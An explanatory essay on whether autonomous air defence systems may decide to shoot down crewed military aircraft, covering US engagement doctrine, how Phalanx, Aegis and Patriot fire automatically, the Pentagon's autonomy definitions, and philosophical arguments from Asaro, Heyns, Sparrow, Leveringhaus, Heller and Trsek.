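# Autonomous weapons and crewed military aircraft: whether machines may decide to shoot, and what government authority adds

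## How a decision to shoot down an aircraft is made

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, mainly to protect ships and bases against missiles that arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for people to handle one at a time. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on these weapons, told Jordan Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026) that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s. The usual targets are missiles and, increasingly, drones, which carry no people. It is harder to say whether a machine may engage a military aircraft with people on board when no person has decided on that particular shot, and whether a human remains responsible for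 the result if an elected government gave permission in advance.

After several nights of drone attacks on an air base in wartime, the commander might set the missile battery guarding the base to engage drones by itself. The battery's radar might then pick up a much faster aircraft that, judging by its speed and the way it turns, is a fast jet, probably with a pilot in it. An uncrewed fighter on patrol, with the same software and permission, could meet the same jet. In either case, the weapon would work as well against the jet as against a drone. Whether it may fire depends partly on what "deciding" to fire consists of, because the launch of an air defence missile comes at the end of a chain of smaller decisions, and software already makes some of them.

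### The steps of an engagement

The most detailed public account of that chain is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the air defence manual for all the US armed services. The Joint Chiefs reissued it in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*. At the most general level, American doctrine does not distinguish between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) puts both under a single mission, together with missiles.

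**Detection.** A radar transmits pulses and receives their echoes, and software discards the echoes from rain, birds and hills. People decide beforehand where to place the sensors and which approaches to watch. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that small, slow, low-flying drones are hard for traditional early warning systems to detect. Fast jets are easier to detect unless they are stealthy.

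A detection becomes a track when software or a human operator judges it to be a real object. The track is a digital record with a common label, so that every ship, battery and aircraft on the data link can refer to the same object. Software does nearly all of this work, and operators correct errors, such as when one aircraft has two track numbers.

**Classification.** Software then classifies the track as a ballistic missile, cruise missile, drone, helicopter or jet, based on its speed, height, manoeuvres and the strength of its radar echo. An operator can correct the result. If any step indicates whether the aircraft has a crew, it is this one, but only by inference, because radar cannot detect who is inside. The inference is usually reliable for a fast jet but not certain, because air forces have flown retired fighters without pilots as target drones, and these look like any other fighter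 on radar.

A person or a machine must then label the track friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. The best-known tool for this is identification friend or foe (IFF). An interrogator on the ground, on a ship or in another aircraft transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder in a friendly aircraft transmits a coded reply. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because airliners and friendly fighters with a broken transponder or the wrong code also fail to give the correct reply.

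So operators look for other evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list, among other methods, a secure voice report that matches the radar contact, recognition of the aircraft's type from its signature without its cooperation, and visual identification, often by a fighter pilot who flies up alongside. If these methods fail, operators can use the flight path. Commanders publish corridors, heights and times for their own aircraft. An aircraft that keeps to them counts as friendly, and one that strays from them may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. Operators may also extend one aircraft's label to others flying in formation with it, a method the manual describes as "guilt by association". A pilot flying in formation with hostile drones could therefore be labelled hostile too.

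Aegis warships and Patriot missile batteries can identify aircraft automatically, with "no man in the loop". The Joint Chiefs value the speed of automatic identification when many aircraft are in the air, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire (Patriot batteries shot down allied jets in 2003), attacks on civilians, or sparing an enemy that the software has labelled a friend. Commanders decide how much certainty to require. Against a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, perhaps with chemical or nuclear warheads, a commander may accept weaker identification and more risk to friendly aircraft so that nothing gets through.

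**Authorisation.** US forces separate the authority to label a contact hostile, the authority to prepare (by sending a fighter towards it or having a battery track it), and engagement authority, the right to order or permit the shot. A hostile label therefore does not by itself permit anyone to shoot. Even when one unit may both prepare and engage, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the engagement as a separate decision.

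The joint force commander holds engagement authority and normally delegates it to an area air defence commander. Depending on the target, commanders can delegate it further to a region, a sector, a battalion or a single firing unit. The lowest short-range units receive it for drones and cruise missiles, and missile batteries receive it for ballistic missiles. For enemy aircraft, it normally stays with the sector commander or someone higher. The crew in the example would therefore need permission to fire at the jet but not at the drones. The Joint Chiefs justify this caution by the risk of hitting friendly aircraft and the risk that a junior command will accidentally widen a conflict, and they do not cite the life of the enemy pilot as a reason.

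Headquarters can also vary how closely it controls a battery. Under centralised control, which is normal for aircraft, the battery must request permission to engage each track. Under decentralised control, it engages within its orders while headquarters monitors it and intervenes only when needed. In a third mode, a unit that has lost all contact with headquarters keeps fighting under its last orders, and its commander takes full responsibility for what it fires at. The manual calls this mode "autonomous", but the term here has nothing to do with machines.

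**Firing.** Software computes the intercept, proposes a launcher and guides the missile. In the ordinary mode, a person gives the command to launch. People can still intervene after that command. "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence but lets missiles already in the air fly on. The emergency order "hold fire" requires the crew to keep even those missiles from reaching the target, if the equipment allows it.

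**Assessment.** The radar shows whether the track has broken up or is still coming. If there is time, the crew fires, checks the result and fires again if necessary. Software can quickly detect whether the missile hit, but people may not learn whether the aircraft was identified correctly until they reach the wreckage.

### Hold, tight and free

In a busy battle no commander can decide on every contact, so US forces use three standing orders. The area air defence commander sets these orders and may delegate that authority to subordinates.

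| Order | What a unit may fire at | What it means for the jet |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on an order from proper higher authority | Safe unless it threatens the unit or a senior commander orders the shot |
| Weapons tight | Only targets that meet the rules for a hostile identification | In danger once it carries a hostile label |
| Weapons free | Any target without a positive identification as friendly | In danger unless it shows that it is friendly |

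Under weapons tight, the normal state, units may fire only at targets identified as hostile, while weapons free lets them fire at any target not identified as friendly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff envisage weapons free, for example, in zones around key government sites while tighter orders apply elsewhere. A commander can set different orders at the same time for different weapons, for different parts of the sky, and for ballistic missiles and aircraft. Under either order, a unit directly threatened by a missile may normally fire at it, whoever launched it.

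These orders are older than the debate over autonomous weapons, and they restrain a person and a program differently. Under "weapons tight", an operator can doubt a hostile label, but a battery in automatic mode fires on it. If software also assigned the label, nobody has looked at that particular aircraft, and the order protects its pilot only as well as the identification criteria do.

### How Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot fire by themselves

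Phalanx is a radar-guided Gatling gun, a warship's last defence against missiles. Horowitz told Schneider that an operator who faces too many incoming missiles can switch on an algorithm that targets and hits them automatically. The gun's own radars search for and track objects, and its computer checks whether each one is approaching the ship at a speed and on a course that make it a threat. If so, the gun fires, corrects its aim by tracking its own bullets, and stops when the target is gone. Phalanx does not check IFF itself, so the crew must keep friendly aircraft clear of it or keep it from firing.

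Aegis connects the radar, computers and missiles of a cruiser or destroyer. The ship's officers enter conditions in advance, which work like if-then statements about a tracked object's speed, height, range, bearing and identity. In the more cautious modes, the system recommends firing, and a sailor must act before anything launches. In the fully automatic mode, it fires at any tracked object that meets the conditions, while the crew watches and can stop it.

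The land-based Patriot system works similarly. In semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and an operator commands each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches unless the operator stops it. Automatic mode is easiest to justify against ballistic missiles, which may leave the crew only seconds to respond.

None of this requires recent AI. Horowitz calls the software in such systems essentially deterministic, meaning that the same inputs produce the same output. Nothing in how these systems work limits them to uncrewed targets. A condition that officers wrote for a subsonic missile skimming the sea will also fit a strike aircraft flying low and fast towards the ship, unless they add a criterion that distinguishes the two. The way commanders set and use these systems has mostly kept automatic fire away from pilots.

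### Degrees of human control and the US definition

A person is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot fire until a person approves the target. A person is "on the loop" when the weapon is operator-supervised, meaning that it engages by itself but someone watches and can stop it. In the third arrangement, a person only activates the weapon and plays no further part in choosing what it hits. The Israeli Harpy, which has targeted radar transmitters since the early 1990s, arguably belongs in this third category, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

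One weapon can run at several of these settings, so the hardware alone does not determine how much control a person has. Just Security reports that the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target. Control also depends on time and workload. A supervisor with two minutes and a clear display can reconsider a target, but with four seconds and thirty tracks can do little except let the system run or shut it off.

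The US definition of an autonomous weapon system covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons, defines one as a system that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition in the directive's first version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted on its release in 2012, had "a human operator" but was otherwise almost identical.

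The Department of Defense's classification of a weapon as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends mainly on whether a person selects the target. If a pilot picks out an enemy fighter and launches a radar-guided missile at it, the missile may switch on its own seeker late in the flight and home in without anyone steering it. The department still classes the missile as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. It classes missiles that lock on after launch the same way, provided that crews use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

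A Patriot battery in automatic mode counts as an autonomous weapon. Its operators activate it and may specify which kinds of track to engage, but its computer selects the particular object to fire at. The classification is the same even if an operator could have stopped the launch, and even though the missile may be much like the one a pilot fires.

A weapon can still count as semi-autonomous if a person chooses a group of aircraft rather than a single one. The Department accepts a "specific target group", and gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example, but it does not accept a type or model of aircraft. An uncrewed fighter is therefore semi-autonomous if it attacks four jets that an operator has picked out, but autonomous if it is ordered to attack any jet of that model in a given area. The distinction is less clear when a group scatters, which aircraft can do faster than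 tanks. A Just Security article describes drones on their way to a tank formation that scatters before they arrive, and says it is uncertain whether the original choice allows them to hunt down the separate tanks.

Not everyone applies the wording as the Pentagon does. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treat the American text as the best example of the standard view and count missile interception systems under it. But they also count missiles that home in on radar transmitters, which Horowitz calls semi-autonomous, and landmines, which the directive does not cover. They report that a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons in 2026, which adds that the weapon can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that this addition excludes less than it seems to, because falling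 debris from an intercepted missile can also kill. A system that shoots down crewed jets meets the condition because it can kill the crew.

The American directive may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new version should expressly cover the software that assigns targets to weapons, as well as the weapons. This would be less new for air defence than for drones, since the battery's or ship's computers have long selected targets. In November 2026, Lundgren and Wood were still using the 2023 wording.

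### What a government or commander can hand down

"Letting the machine decide" can refer to any of several decisions, from the most general to the most particular:

1. **The choice to go to war**, or to use force at all, which belongs to political leaders.
2. **The rules of engagement.** In the United States the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules, and commanders add rules for a particular mission.
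3. **The area and the period.** Commanders mark out zones of airspace and set hold, tight or free for a given place and time. The Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area that its commanders and operators intend, and otherwise to break off or obtain further input from an operator.
4. **The class of target**: ballistic missiles, drones, hostile fighters. To permit the engagement of a whole class before any member of it has appeared is a form of advance authorisation.
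5. **The single shot** at this contact, now.

When an air defence system is in automatic mode, software already decides each shot, while people make all the higher-level decisions. The dispute is over whether people may delegate the shot in the same way when the targets are crewed military aircraft. Some hold that a person must decide each time a crew may be killed. Others hold that machines may decide to shoot down these aircraft on much the same terms as they now engage missiles and drones. According to the government-authority argument, if an elected government has authorised the machine's engagements, humans remain responsible for them even though no person decided on the particular shot.

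## The view that a person must decide each time a crew may be killed

People who hold this view would require a person to decide whether the battery fires at the fast jet that appears among the drones over the air base. That person would have to know that a shot will probably kill someone, consider what the radar and radios show about this particular aircraft, and have enough time and authority to refuse. Supporters would insist on this however accurate the software is, and even though the laws of war let an enemy kill a military pilot without warning.

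Most of the people who argued for this view were writing about robots that might hunt insurgents through a town, and much of their worry was that bystanders would die. Few were thinking of pilots, so some of their arguments apply to a fighter jet better than others.

### The duty not to delegate

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, argued in 2012 that there is a duty not to let machines start using lethal force without direct human supervision. He reasons from how armed forces delegate authority. At every layer from commander-in-chief to private, a person holds both the authority to use force and the responsibility for it. A commander may let a subordinate judge whether force is right, but must then oversee how the subordinate does so. This delegation is legitimate because the subordinate can also bear responsibility. Asaro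 concludes that nobody can delegate this authority to a machine, because a machine cannot bear that responsibility.

He also argues that killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and that rules alone cannot guarantee this because someone has to judge whether a rule fits the case. He compares this with the courts, where defendants have the right to dispute whether a law should apply to what they did and to have human beings consider the question. Asaro would not replace a judge with a computer, however accurate its verdicts. With weapons, too, he separates a machine's error rate from its right to decide. If software could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones better than any soldier, he would use it to advise soldiers.

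Asaro requires the person who decides to have training, good information and time to deliberate, and to be accountable for the result. He thinks someone who has to approve targets as fast as a screen lists them may be no better than an automatic system. His rule is therefore stricter than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. An operator with four seconds to assess thirty tracks would not satisfy it, even if the battery needed a button press before each launch.

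The argument about delegation applies just as strongly when the target is a pilot, because it concerns who may hold the authority to kill. An elected government can authorise the defence of its airspace and pass that authority down through ministers, generals and colonels, but on Asaro's account the last to hold it must be a person.

The comparison with courts is weaker. A trial is held to decide whether someone is guilty, but in war a uniform is nearly enough to make someone a lawful target. Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), points out that the laws of war let an enemy target uniformed combatants anywhere, at any time and with any amount of force, so it is hard to see what a hearing for the pilot would decide. Asaro says that attackers must weigh combatants' lives as well as civilians' against the military gain. But the legal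 rule of proportionality counts only the expected harm to civilians, as Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, described it in a 2013 report to the United Nations. A better defense of Asaro is that the law permits the shot but doesn't require it, so someone still has to choose whether to fire on the particular aircraft.

The comparison applies again in peacetime. If a reconnaissance plane crosses a border, its crew are not combatants in any war, and it matters a great deal whether they are lost, spying or about to attack. According to the peace organisation WILPF, Heyns held that human rights law is relevant to all situations short of armed conflict.

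### Dignity

Heyns said in 2013 that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should therefore not have life and death powers over humans, according to JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). Mortality matters here because a person who orders a death has a life to lose and knows what losing it would mean, while a machine can register only that a track has disappeared. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reported that Heyns told the Human Rights Council that the taking of any human life deserves at least some deliberation. In a later chapter, which Heller quotes, he wrote that a human being should "decide afresh" each time, even if a machine would be more accurate. He suggested that letting the machine decide treats the person targeted as an object. He meant this to protect soldiers too, and WILPF reports him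 as saying that the right to dignity in conflict includes that of combatants.

In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow comes closer to the case of the jet, because he concedes much of the argument about civilians. He says that in air-to-air combat it is relatively easy to tell military aircraft from civilian ones, and that machines might eventually do it better than people. His objection concerns what attackers owe their enemies. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that whatever we do intentionally to other people, even in war, we must do to them as persons. A soldier can meet this condition while killing an enemy by recognising the enemy as a human being whose part in the war makes the attack permissible. Sparrow argues that when a machine selects the target, in a sense nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

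Sparrow then points out that his own argument works only if the robot does the killing. If the robot is a tool, the killer is the officer who launched it, who is in much the same position as one who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away without knowing who is there. Sparrow therefore turns to what the act expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead no suffering, but it is wrong because it shows contempt, and social convention partly determines what counts as contempt. He cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to letting robots kill people, and he interprets it as a widespread belief that killing someone by robot treats them like vermin. He admits that an argument from convention is much weaker than critics of these weapons might like, but he thinks it is strong enough to support a ban.

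Sparrow's second argument, which depends on convention, is weaker still for pilots. Someone who recoils from a robot that hunts people on the ground may not feel the same about a missile battery that fires at a bomber. Conventions also change, and the argument would lose its basis if the public became used to automatic air defence. Heyns's argument does not depend on public opinion, but it rests on a premise that some people reject.

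One of them is the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*. He argues that combatants have no moral claim against being attacked by their enemies, and that killing in war is already impersonal and partly random. A mortar shell, for example, kills whoever happens to be near its point of impact. If that does not violate the dignity of the people killed, he sees no reason why a machine would violate it by firing at one enemy combatant instead of another.

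### Mercy and doubt

Leveringhaus's own argument against these weapons does not depend on dignity. It rests on the ability to refuse, which he considers distinctive of human agency. Soldiers have often held their fire, even when ordered to shoot, but an autonomous weapon that has selected a target carries out its program, and no one at the point of firing can revise the decision. He does not say that enemy combatants have a right to this restraint, but people may have good reasons, such as pity, not to do something they are entitled to do. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that people capable of mercy can choose not to kill even where killing is permissible.

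Military pilots have sometimes chosen to spare an enemy crew. In December 1943 the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler caught up with an American B-17 bomber so badly damaged that he could see wounded men inside. The bomber was a lawful target, but Stigler flew beside it until it was out over the sea and let it go.

Stigler could see the crew, however, while a missile operator sees a symbol on a screen, so mercy must be rare among missile operators. Leveringhaus also concedes that losing human agency could be acceptable if autonomous weapons saved enough lives. His argument therefore raises the standard such weapons must meet, but cannot support a rule without exceptions.

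An operator needs less information to doubt that a target is hostile than to feel mercy for the people in it. Without seeing a face, the operator can still wonder why a supposed attacker has slowed down or turned away, or why it is flying where friendly aircraft usually fly. This doubt protects a friendly pilot with a broken transponder, and it may protect an enemy who is trying to surrender or defect and can show this only by how they fly. Sparrow thinks that recognising surrender remains hard for machines even where identifying military targets is easy. He considers "surrender beacons" more feasible for military vehicles and vessels than for individual soldiers, but sees no easy way for a machine to recognise an enemy who is too badly damaged to be a threat.

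Unlike the argument from dignity, this one depends on how well machines perform. An engineer could program a battery to hold its fire whenever the evidence is weak. If it spared more of the aircraft that should not be shot down than human crews do, doubt would become a reason to use the machine. The record of mistaken shoot-downs is therefore relevant to this argument, though it could not settle the question for Asaro or Heyns.

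### Arguments that depended on civilians

Human Rights Watch has campaigned on autonomous weapons for longer than most organisations, and coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots when it began in 2013. As early as 2014, it argued in *Shaking the Foundations* that fully autonomous weapons undermined human dignity and threatened the rights to life and to a remedy.

In March 2026, Human Rights Watch responded to the Pentagon's refusal to accept limits that the AI company Anthropic had set on military use of its models, including one that excluded fully autonomous weapons. *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) mainly objects that such weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants and cannot understand the subtle clues that reveal what people intend. It adds that their opacity would make it difficult to hold operators or developers accountable,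 and that biased algorithms could disproportionately harm women, people of color and people with disabilities, among others. Human Rights Watch asked the governments then meeting in Geneva to strengthen a draft treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

Most of these concerns have little to do with a fighter pilot in wartime. Air defence software has no access to the pilot's skin colour or sex, and it does not need to read anyone's intentions to establish that a hostile fighter is a military target. The concern about accountability does apply, and whether anyone can fairly take the blame for a machine's shot is a separate dispute. The concern about civilians applies only in part. Airliners share the sky with military aircraft, and a system allowed to fire at crewed jets can mistake one for the other. But that is a reason to require reliable identification, which a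 machine could in principle achieve.

Asaro's argument also relied partly on the difficulty of judging when civilians lose their protection by taking part in hostilities. The Red Cross's guidance on this question calls for judgements about cause, harm and motive that he thought no program could make. A pilot flying a bomber towards its target raises none of these difficulties. That leaves the claims that only a responsible person can receive the authority to kill and that a death deserves someone's consideration, and the hope that a person might hold back. Only the possibility of restraint could ever save a pilot's life, and the main defender of that argument is willing to trade it away.

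### Why missiles and drones are different

The simplest reason to accept automatic fire at missiles and drones is that nobody is inside them, so no one has to weigh whether to kill or spare a crew. Defenders of human control have given other reasons. Asaro thought that treaty negotiators could discuss exemptions for missile defences and for systems that a person supervises. Sparrow excludes the Phalanx gun from his definition of autonomous weapons. He calls a weapon autonomous only if, even when it works perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why, and he regards Phalanx as merely automatic.

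These other reasons apply equally to crewed aircraft, since Phalanx also engages aircraft, as Heyns's report notes. If the gun is acceptable because it is simple, or because sailors are watching it, it is just as acceptable when it fires at a strike aircraft with a pilot on board. Anyone who wants to let it fire at uncrewed targets but not crewed ones has to base the distinction on whether people are on board.

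Requiring a considered human decision can endanger the people under attack. If a jet is flying low and fast towards a ship whose crew have only a few seconds, they may die because the rule protects a pilot who is trying to kill them. However, the usual danger to a ship comes from the weapons an aircraft releases, often from far away, and the view allows a machine to shoot at those. This can protect the ship in many attacks, but not from a jet that comes close to use its gun, and it does not stop the aircraft from returning with more missiles.

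The rule also requires defenders to know which aircraft have crews, which they can only infer from radar. This inference becomes less reliable as air forces build uncrewed combat aircraft the size of fighters, like the American prototype X-47B that Heyns's report mentioned. Applied consistently, the rule would require a person to decide whenever someone might be on board. An enemy could exploit this by sending uncrewed jets that look crewed on radar, and the more it built, the more often defenders would wait for a human decision about an empty aircraft.

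### Heller's criticism

Heller, who teaches international law at the University of Copenhagen, thinks this whole literature compares machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives the battlefield accurately, reasons well, controls fear and anger, and reliably acts on decisions. He argues that decades of psychological research show that people in danger do none of this dependably. Few soldiers in a firefight reflect on the meaning of taking a life, because most are trying to survive. He considers compassion irrelevant to obeying the laws of war and says that it sometimes leads to bad results, and that stress and anger do far more harm than compassion does good.

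In air defence, his evidence on the limits of human attention and reaction is more damaging to this view than his evidence on stress, because a missile crew in a large raid works under just the conditions in which people judge badly. He cites studies that found lower rates of post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat, and takes them as a sign that people who kill at a distance feel the burden less. But stress rates are weak evidence of whether people thought carefully before they fired.

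Heller also argues that machines don't decide anything, because they execute targeting rules that people gave them. When an autonomous weapon kills, he says, a person has decided to kill, and it isn't new for that person to do so without choosing the particular victim. A helicopter can drop a Mark 46 torpedo after a sonar contact, and the torpedo seeks any submarine in its range. The American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War could lie in deep water and fire a torpedo by itself at any Soviet submarine whose sound it recognised. Because submarines have crews, CAPTOR is close to an autonomous missile battery that may fire at crewed jets. Heller says that armed forces have long used weapons like CAPTOR without ethical objection.

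Asaro can answer the point about language by saying instead that no person made a decision about *this* aircraft, which is true whether or not the machine "decided" in any deep sense. The precedents are harder to dismiss. One can say that CAPTOR was wrong as well, and Sparrow observes that such comparisons may make people more uneasy about the older weapons, but anyone who takes this position must object to much more than new technology.

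The best reply to the objection about the idealised soldier is that the duty never depended on people being good at the task. Countries keep human judges even though they know judges are sometimes tired, biased or wrong, and they deal with this through training, time and appeals. Asaro asks for the same approach in war, arguing that if operators judge badly under pressure, commanders should reduce the pressure and give them better tools. A battery could require both the software and the operator to agree before it fires at a crewed aircraft. The software would then catch many of the operator's mistakes without starting an engagement on its own.

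This arrangement would keep much of the accuracy that Heller expects from machines but lose their speed. Sparrow himself notes that modern air combat can depend on decisions made in seconds, and that an enemy can jam the links between an uncrewed aircraft and its operators. A ground battery with several minutes' warning may lose little by waiting. But an uncrewed fighter that met a crewed one after losing contact with its base would not be allowed to fire, and would probably lose.

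### The pilot whom nobody saw

People already kill pilots they have never seen. A missile crew fires at a track, and a fighter pilot can launch at another aircraft far beyond the range of sight. Heller says that people bombed from 25,000 feet are as nameless and faceless to the attacker as anyone killed by an autonomous weapon, and that the victim of a long-range missile could not tell whether a human or a machine had fired it. Leveringhaus makes a similar point about NATO's pilots over Kosovo, who flew at 15,000 feet, released their bombs at the coordinates they had received and went home. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow's paper of the same name, argues that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory, and that using an autonomous weapon is consistent with respect if it would kill fewer civilians.

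Heyns asked for deliberation, which does not require seeing the enemy's face. If respect did require that, most modern air warfare would be as wrong as the autonomous kind. An operator who fires at a track labelled as a hostile fighter can know that there is probably a person in it, and knows what it is to die. Leveringhaus adds that even a bomber pilot at high altitude has to decide whether to press the button, and can decline. Neither Heyns nor Leveringhaus needs to claim that operators usually stop to think, only that someone is there who could.

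The officer who set the battery to automatic also knew that hostile fighters have pilots and what death is. Defenders of the view therefore have to explain why a person must have this knowledge in mind at the moment of the shot, when the officer had it an hour earlier. Their best explanation is that the officer could judge only a type of aircraft, while the operator can judge the particular aircraft being targeted. During that hour, the two governments may have agreed a ceasefire, or the jet may have jettisoned its bombs and turned for home. An officer can write conditions in advance for some of these possibilities, but only for those the officer has thought of.

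The value of the later decision depends on what the operator can find out. A fighter pilot who flies alongside an intruder over a disputed border can see its weapons and any damage, and can try to signal to its crew. An operator in the middle of a mass raid may have only an aircraft's speed, height and label, the same information on which the software would have fired.

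## The view that machines may decide to shoot down crewed military aircraft

Supporters of this view would let a machine decide to shoot down a crewed military aircraft, provided that it identifies aircraft at least as well as people do. They see little reason to wait for an operator if operators often have no more evidence than the software. They add that a person who has to approve each shot may answer too late or be out of contact.

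Few defenders of autonomous weapons have written about crewed aircraft in particular. The most developed case is *Cutting the Cord* (Trsek, 2014), a research paper for the US Air Force's Air War College. Rob Trsek was then a lieutenant colonel who had led formations of F-15 fighters. He knew how pilots identify the aircraft they shoot at, and much of his case rests on how rarely they do it by eye. He ran no experiments and did not speak for the Air Force.

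### Why an aircraft is easier to identify than a person

The 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions allows armed forces to attack objects that contribute to military action by their nature, location, purpose or use, if destroying them offers a definite military advantage. A house becomes a target only because of where it stands or what people do in it, so an attacker has to find out what is happening inside. A bomber is a target by nature, so in wartime an attacker who has identified an aircraft as an enemy bomber has mostly established that attacking it is lawful, apart from exceptions such as a crew that is surrendering.

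Software is better at identifying types of object than at judging what people are doing. Trsek wrote in 2014 that machines might be unable to tell a terrorist in ordinary clothes from a civilian, but had already proved able to tell apart "things", such as tanks, surface-to-air missile systems and fighters. His claim is about recognition, and he doesn't argue that the people inside a fighter matter less. Someone who thinks that every death deserves a human decision could therefore accept his claim and still object to a machine deciding to shoot.

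Trsek also calls the air a more "sterile" environment than the ground. No one lives there, and governments often close the airspace over a war, as Ukraine did in February 2022. Where the airspace stays open, however, a single airliner can carry a few hundred civilians. Trsek defines the risk of using a weapon as R = P × C, where P is the probability of misidentifying the target and C is the harm that follows. The number of people aboard an airliner makes C large.

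A weapon that makes fewer mistakes can still kill more civilians, as some invented numbers show. A ground weapon that wrongly attacks a car once in 100 engagements, and kills four civilians each time, causes an average of 0.04 civilian deaths per engagement. An air defence weapon that wrongly attacks an airliner once in 1,000 engagements, and kills 200 civilians each time, causes 0.2, or five times as many. An emptier sky therefore supports the argument only where airliners are absent or the system almost never mistakes one for a target. Airliners broadcast their identity and position, which makes the second condition easier to meet, although a transponder can fail.

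Military aircraft can also be identified by their radars' characteristic transmissions, by the characteristic echoes from their shapes and engines, and by the known bases they take off from. Trsek says that fighters can engage each other at more than 20 or 30 miles, well before either pilot can see the other aircraft. The pilot accepts a "hostile" label from onboard instruments, a radar aircraft or both, and fires with intent to kill. Trsek thinks the pilot's own senses add little if software can read the same instruments.

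But the enemy controls some of these signals. A fighter can switch off its radar and search with an infrared sensor, which detects heat and transmits nothing. The fighter still reflects radar and gives off heat, but its own radar pattern, one of the better clues to its type, disappears. Even perfect recognition of the type doesn't always show whose aircraft it is. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both fly the Su-27.

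### Rules of engagement that a program can follow

US rules of engagement always preserve the right of self-defence, and they let forces respond to a hostile act or signs of hostile intent. Trsek concedes that a machine cannot "feel threatened", so someone would have to define hostile acts and hostile intent in terms of quantities. He thinks this is "well within reach" in air combat. The quantities he lists include the other aircraft's heading, range, height, speed and rate of approach, its reply to IFF, where it took off, what type of radar it carries, and whether that radar is searching or has begun to track a target.

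A commander would then set the level of confidence required before the machine fires, with a different threshold for each type of target. For the jet over the air base, the commander might require two failed IFF interrogations, a take-off from an enemy airfield and a 95 percent match with the stored signature of an enemy fighter. If the match were only 90 percent, the battery would not fire. A commander who was more worried about a raid than about shooting down the wrong aircraft could lower the threshold to 85 percent. Trsek's example of the technology is the AIM-9X, a short-range missile whose infrared seeker compares the target's image with stored images of aircraft. He argues that no commander could impose such a threshold uniformly on human pilots, because each has a different sense of what "fairly sure" means.

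He acknowledges that a demanding threshold will sometimes let an attacker through, because a machine that cannot meet it doesn't fire. He also acknowledges that an error in translating the rules into code could have widespread effects. Unlike one pilot's confusion, it could cause every aircraft running the faulty program to make the same mistake on the same night.

Trsek's list of quantities is more convincing once a government has declared an enemy's armed forces hostile. US forces may then attack them because of who they are, so the program needs to establish only identity. In a peacetime border incident, it would have to establish intent. Trsek's factors are a less reliable guide to that, because a lost crew and an attacking crew may fly the same course at the same speed.

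Trsek's view of mercy is nearly the opposite of Leveringhaus's. He lists pity and empathy alongside fatigue, fear and racism as influences that can lead combatants to misapply their orders. He says that lethal force need only comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and that any further moral judgement belongs to the individual. Still, he admits that nobody can count how many lives human kindness or cruelty has saved or cost in past wars. He holds the commander who chose the threshold responsible for a mistaken shot. The government-authority argument extends that responsibility up to elected leaders.

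### Missiles, drone swarms and crewed jets

Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research and AI programmes, is the Pentagon official who argues most prominently for faster machine decisions. In an interview with Pirate Wires (2026), he described scenarios that he had put to Anthropic during their dispute over contract terms. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where everyone is asleep, and a defence system uses AI to destroy them with a laser. In another, hypersonic missiles are approaching and the defenders have 90 seconds to act. Anthropic has denied parts of Michael's account of the talks, but the scenarios can be considered whichever account is right.

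Michael also cited Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, part of which would be in orbit. He said that people can't sit in space waiting to aim interceptors, and that AI might have to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to use. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*, he told a Senate subcommittee in May 2026 that the interceptor should ideally hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of the missile's launch, before the missile releases decoys and multiple munitions.

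All of these targets are uncrewed, but some of the reasoning also applies to jets. A raid of thirty bombers can overwhelm an operator just as a swarm of drones can, and an uncrewed fighter far from its base has no more room for a person than a satellite has. Michael's reason for thinking the risk low applies less well. He told a podcast that an intercept in space is low-risk because "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you", as SecurityWeek reported. A missile in flight is nearly always heading for a target, but a crewed jet may instead be patrolling, escorting another aircraft or going home, and its crew can change their minds. A false alarm over an air base can also kill a friendly pilot, where the same error in orbit may waste an interceptor.

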